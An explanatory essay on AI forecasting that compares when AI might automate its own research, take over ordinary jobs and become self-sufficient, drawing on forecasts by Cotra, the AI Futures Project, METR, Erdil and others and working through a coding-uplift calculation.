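Most people could lose their bargaining power well before AI became self-sufficient. If a government got its revenue from AI and its security from drones, it might need only the few thousand technicians who kept the machines running. Those technicians could shut everything down by refusing to work, which would give them enormous leverage until AI became self-sufficient.

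## Which milestone would come first, and when

The technicians' leverage would last until AI became self-sufficient, which might happen two years or fifty years after it had taken over most other work. Forecasters now disagree more about gaps like this than about when the first milestone will arrive. Cotra (2026) observes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that many people who don't worry much about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to change the physical world.

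Cotra suggests a question that shows this. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and other hardware. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields then make in each calendar year? People who answer "two" and "fifty" may agree completely about 2028 but disagree about most of what happens afterward.

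The definitions don't determine the order of the milestones. AI could automate its own research but be unable to do plumbing, or it could take over most jobs while the world's few AI researchers kept theirs. Self-sufficiency is a partial exception, because AI that has to keep growing until it reaches physical limits would need some ability to do research, though it wouldn't need to cut hair or judge court cases.

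### Would automated research bring the rest?

Cotra expects AI research and AI production to determine how quickly AI advances in every other sector, with research coming first. Once AI research reached parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Progress would accelerate, and the resulting AI could probably learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Those skills would include mining, electrical engineering, making chips and operating robots. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

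Forecasters at the AI Futures Project make a similar assumption. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from a model that leaves out any help AI might give in designing and producing hardware. Eli Lifland therefore shortens the model's estimate of the time from an Automated Coder (which a company would rather keep than all its software engineers) to TED-AI (which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks). Brendan Halstead also shortens it, by randomly capping that time in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or not at all. These adjustments are judgements, since nobody has data on how much automated research helps a chip factory.

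Some people at CSET's workshop expected AI to need costly new data for each field. Arvind Narayanan gives a reason in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra. He thinks AI can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to do so "within real organizations doing real tasks". Developers then have to wait for the data, and customers may not want to use a system that is still making mistakes as it learns.

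Better learning would shorten only part of that wait. Suppose an AI has to see a certain fault in a chip factory 120 times before it can fix it reliably, and the fault occurs once a month. The AI would need ten years of experience at one factory. An AI that needed a hundredth as much data would have enough after two faults, or two months. But a wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced factory, and the AI would still have to wait that long to find out whether its new settings had improved the finished chips. Skills should therefore transfer quickly to work where trials are fast and cheap, such as a lot of office work, and more slowly to medicine, construction and chipmaking.

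The evidence so far is mixed. Models meant mainly for writing and coding can control a simulated humanoid robot, but AI's economic effects stayed small even as GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on the GDPval benchmark. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* concludes that such benchmarks are a flawed way to predict job automation.

### The case for ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the start-up Mechanize, argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy. They attribute only a small part of past growth to formal research, and much of the rest to giving workers more equipment. They also argue that research takes much more than abstract reasoning, so by the time AI could do all of a researcher's job, it would already have taken over much other work.

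Research and development is a much smaller part of the economy than labor as a whole. The United States spends about 3.5% of its output on research and development of all kinds, while well over half of its national income goes to workers. But AI won't necessarily learn the most valuable work first. AI companies know their own work in detail, can test code in seconds and don't need a customer's permission to experiment. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, while in early 2026 most French firms using generative AI had not yet seen a gain in productivity.

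Erdil and Barnett's argument is stronger for what happens later. If automated research runs short of chips, much of the money to buy more will have to come from AI that does ordinary work. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, although it expects that growth to slow.

### What each order might look like

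In a scenario like the one Cotra expects, AI agents could run a leading company's research by about 2030, and a year later its human researchers would only slow them down. AI would replace office workers next, because an AI that learns quickly needs no new equipment to do their jobs. Electricians and people who can assemble robots would be in great demand for a few years, until there were enough robots to replace them too. Current sales are little help in judging how long that would take, because, as Denain and Rivière caution, production of humanoids is growing from tiny numbers and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

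AI could also take over AI research with little effect on employment. It would displace thousands of researchers, too few to show up in national statistics. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone "will suddenly put us all out of work". In 2032, for example, AI might be proving theorems and designing its own successors while hospitals waited for clinical trials and most firms were still reorganising. Chips might be so valuable for research that paying people to answer customers' calls was cheaper than using AI. This outcome is more likely if the software explosion stalls, or if AI's new abilities are limited to work that a computer can check.

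If Erdil and Barnett are right, developers might instead automate one occupation after another, perhaps starting with bookkeeping and customer service. Agents would do most office work by the late 2030s, while people at AI companies still decided which experiments got the chips. Income from the agents would pay for more data centres, and research would speed up mainly because compute grew. The change would then appear in employment statistics before it appeared in any index of research automation.

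Self-sufficiency could even come before most job losses if the AI industry automates itself as quickly as Cotra expects. Schools, courts and restaurants are under much less pressure to automate, and laws or customers may stop them. AI could then survive without people while most people still had jobs, and employment figures would not show this.

### The dates forecasters give

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI in May 2026 that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration with a model less capable than the best ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its author's estimate of the chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

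On November 13, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expected superintelligence sooner than he had earlier in the year, when he would have put it at least most of a decade away. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

| Milestone | Forecaster and date of forecast | When | Conditions and qualifications |
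|---|---|---|---|
| AI research adequacy: AI alone can just barely make progress | Cotra, April 2026 | By about 2028 | "Very close" already |
| AI research parity: losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people | Cotra, April 2026 | About 2030 | A couple of years after adequacy |
| AI research supremacy: removing the people would speed research up | Cotra, April 2026 | About 2031 | Within a year of parity |
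| AI production adequacy, parity and supremacy | Cotra, April 2026 | Later still | Depends on how fast companies install AI and build robots |
| Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
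| More than 99% of AI R&D automated | METR, February 2026 | Late 2032 (median) | Compute and algorithms improve at current rates |
| Full automation of AI R&D | Redwood Research, 2026 | Just under 30% chance by the end of 2028 | |
| A model trains its successor from start to finish | Clark in Import AI, May 2026 | Possibly by 2027 or 2028 | Perhaps not one of the best models |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI, October 2025 | March 2028 | A company target |
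| AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Patel, November 2026 | Within a couple of years | |
| AI as good as the best experts in every field | Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 | |
| Full automation | Erdil, November 2026 | 2040 (median) | |
| Self-sufficient AI | Cotra in Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | More likely than not by early 2036, possibly by 2031 | The AI industry adopts AI within a couple of years of its being capable |
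| Self-sufficient AI | Lee, in Cotra and Lee, 2026 | About 2076 (median), under 10% chance by 2046 | 10–20% chance of never |

Most of the dates for automated research fall between 2027 and 2032, but the two medians for self-sufficient AI are about 40 years apart. Lee could accept nearly all the early dates. In the conversation, Cotra recalls that Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. His forecast for self-sufficient AI is long because of the robots it would need. Even after somebody builds a robot prototype with all the qualities of a human body, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

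The dates for research agree partly because several forecasters used the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest reason for their November update was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation. If METR is wrong about the acceleration or its cause, several of these forecasts would share the error.

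Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI point to late 2027, and its staff's estimates of their own speed-up point to mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the AI Futures Model, using only simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. That date deserves the least weight because few simulations had such a large speed-up, so the forecast depends on how the model behaves in its most extreme runs. Using only simulations with a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gives a later date.

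These forecasters also change their minds often. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would arrive before 2029, and by November he expected it in 2027. Lifland's median for TED-AI moved from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 that November. In August 2026 the project judged that AI was advancing 70–90% as fast as in its scenario *AI 2027*. Three months later it found that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. They deserve credit for revising their views in public, but another surprise could easily move the dates by a year or more in either direction.

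Some of the later dates in the table may be outdated. Cotra wrote in November that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, far sooner than the gaps in the April forecast suggest. METR's 2032 forecast, by Thomas Kwa, is nine months older than its assessment of Anthropic and uses deliberately conservative assumptions. Even so, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035 in most of his simulations. For AI research, the cautious and aggressive models therefore differ mainly in timing, by about five years.

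### A forecast worked through

A simple calculation shows where such dates come from. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the extra output due to AI is the uplift minus 1. The AI Futures Project assumes that this extra output grows exponentially. The time until an Automated Coder arrives is then

months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

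In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the extra output doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the extra output would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

| What changes | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
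| Nothing | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift is 1.7 | 4.8 | 24 | August 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Target is 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 4 and doubling in 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 | May 2027 |
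| Uplift of 1.04, doubling in 10 months and a target of 32 | 9.6 | 96 | August 2034 |

Most of these alternatives are based on some evidence. The 1.04 is the low end of METR's experiment with software developers, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. The 1.7 is a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for AI research labour as a whole, so the figure for coding alone is probably higher. The 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The 3.5 months comes from the trend in such surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model. The target of 32 comes from the full AI Futures Model. The ten-month doubling time is just Kokotajlo's estimate doubled, to show what a slowdown would do.

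The wait depends much more on the doubling time than on the target. Doubling the doubling time doubles the wait, while raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, because the extra output is growing so fast by then. A simple exponential may also underestimate growth near the end, because in the full model the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more coding tasks.

A newer estimate gives a much earlier date. In November, Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12. From there, the extra output only has to grow from 11 to 19, which would take four months at Kokotajlo's pace and put the milestone in March 2027. But if the speed-up rose from 2 to 12 in under three months, the extra output doubled about every three weeks, which is hard to believe. More likely, Kokotajlo's estimate was too low, the staff's is too high, or they measure different things.

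Comparing the staff's own estimates over time is more informative. They reported a fourfold speed-up in the spring and a twelvefold one in November, so their estimates imply that the extra output doubled about every four months. That roughly supports Kokotajlo's assumption about the pace, even if the level is wrong. If the true speed-up in November was only fourfold, the same calculation gives December 2027.

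The project also estimated the date from AI companies' revenue and from METR's time horizons. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the inputs, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Halstead thought the combined model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

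Forecasters at the AI Futures Project had already reached very different dates with the same model and data because they chose different inputs. In a reply to a reader, the project explained why Lifland's forecast was later than Kokotajlo's. Changing the doubling time for time horizons from 4 to 4.5 months moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from June to October 2028. Also using Lifland's view of how long a task such an AI must be able to handle moved it to December 2029, a total delay of 18 months.

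### How much the wording changes the date

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. The AI Futures Project notes that the corresponding year for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although both questions asked when machines would be able to do human work better and more cheaply. Forecasts also depended heavily on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or by what year it would have a given chance of being reached.

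*What to do if you take AGI seriously* reports that the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the same team's survey a year before. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, yet the choice of definition made about five times as much difference as that year did.

Forecasters also have to specify whether they assume that governments and companies will try to slow AI down. Before August 2026, the AI Futures Project wasn't clear about this, and some of its forecasters ignored deliberate slowdowns even though its documents implied that they had accounted for them. It now gives dates that are based on AI advancing as fast as is technically possible. If a treaty paused development in 2027 and a Superhuman AI Researcher didn't arrive until the 2030s, the delay wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

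Newer surveys include more questions about AI's consequences. An early 2026 survey covered academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but US economic growth of only about 2.5% a year and a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work, in line with an ageing population. Prediction markets at the time gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Both forecasts could come true if AGI, under the markets' definition, arrives years before AI can replace most workers.
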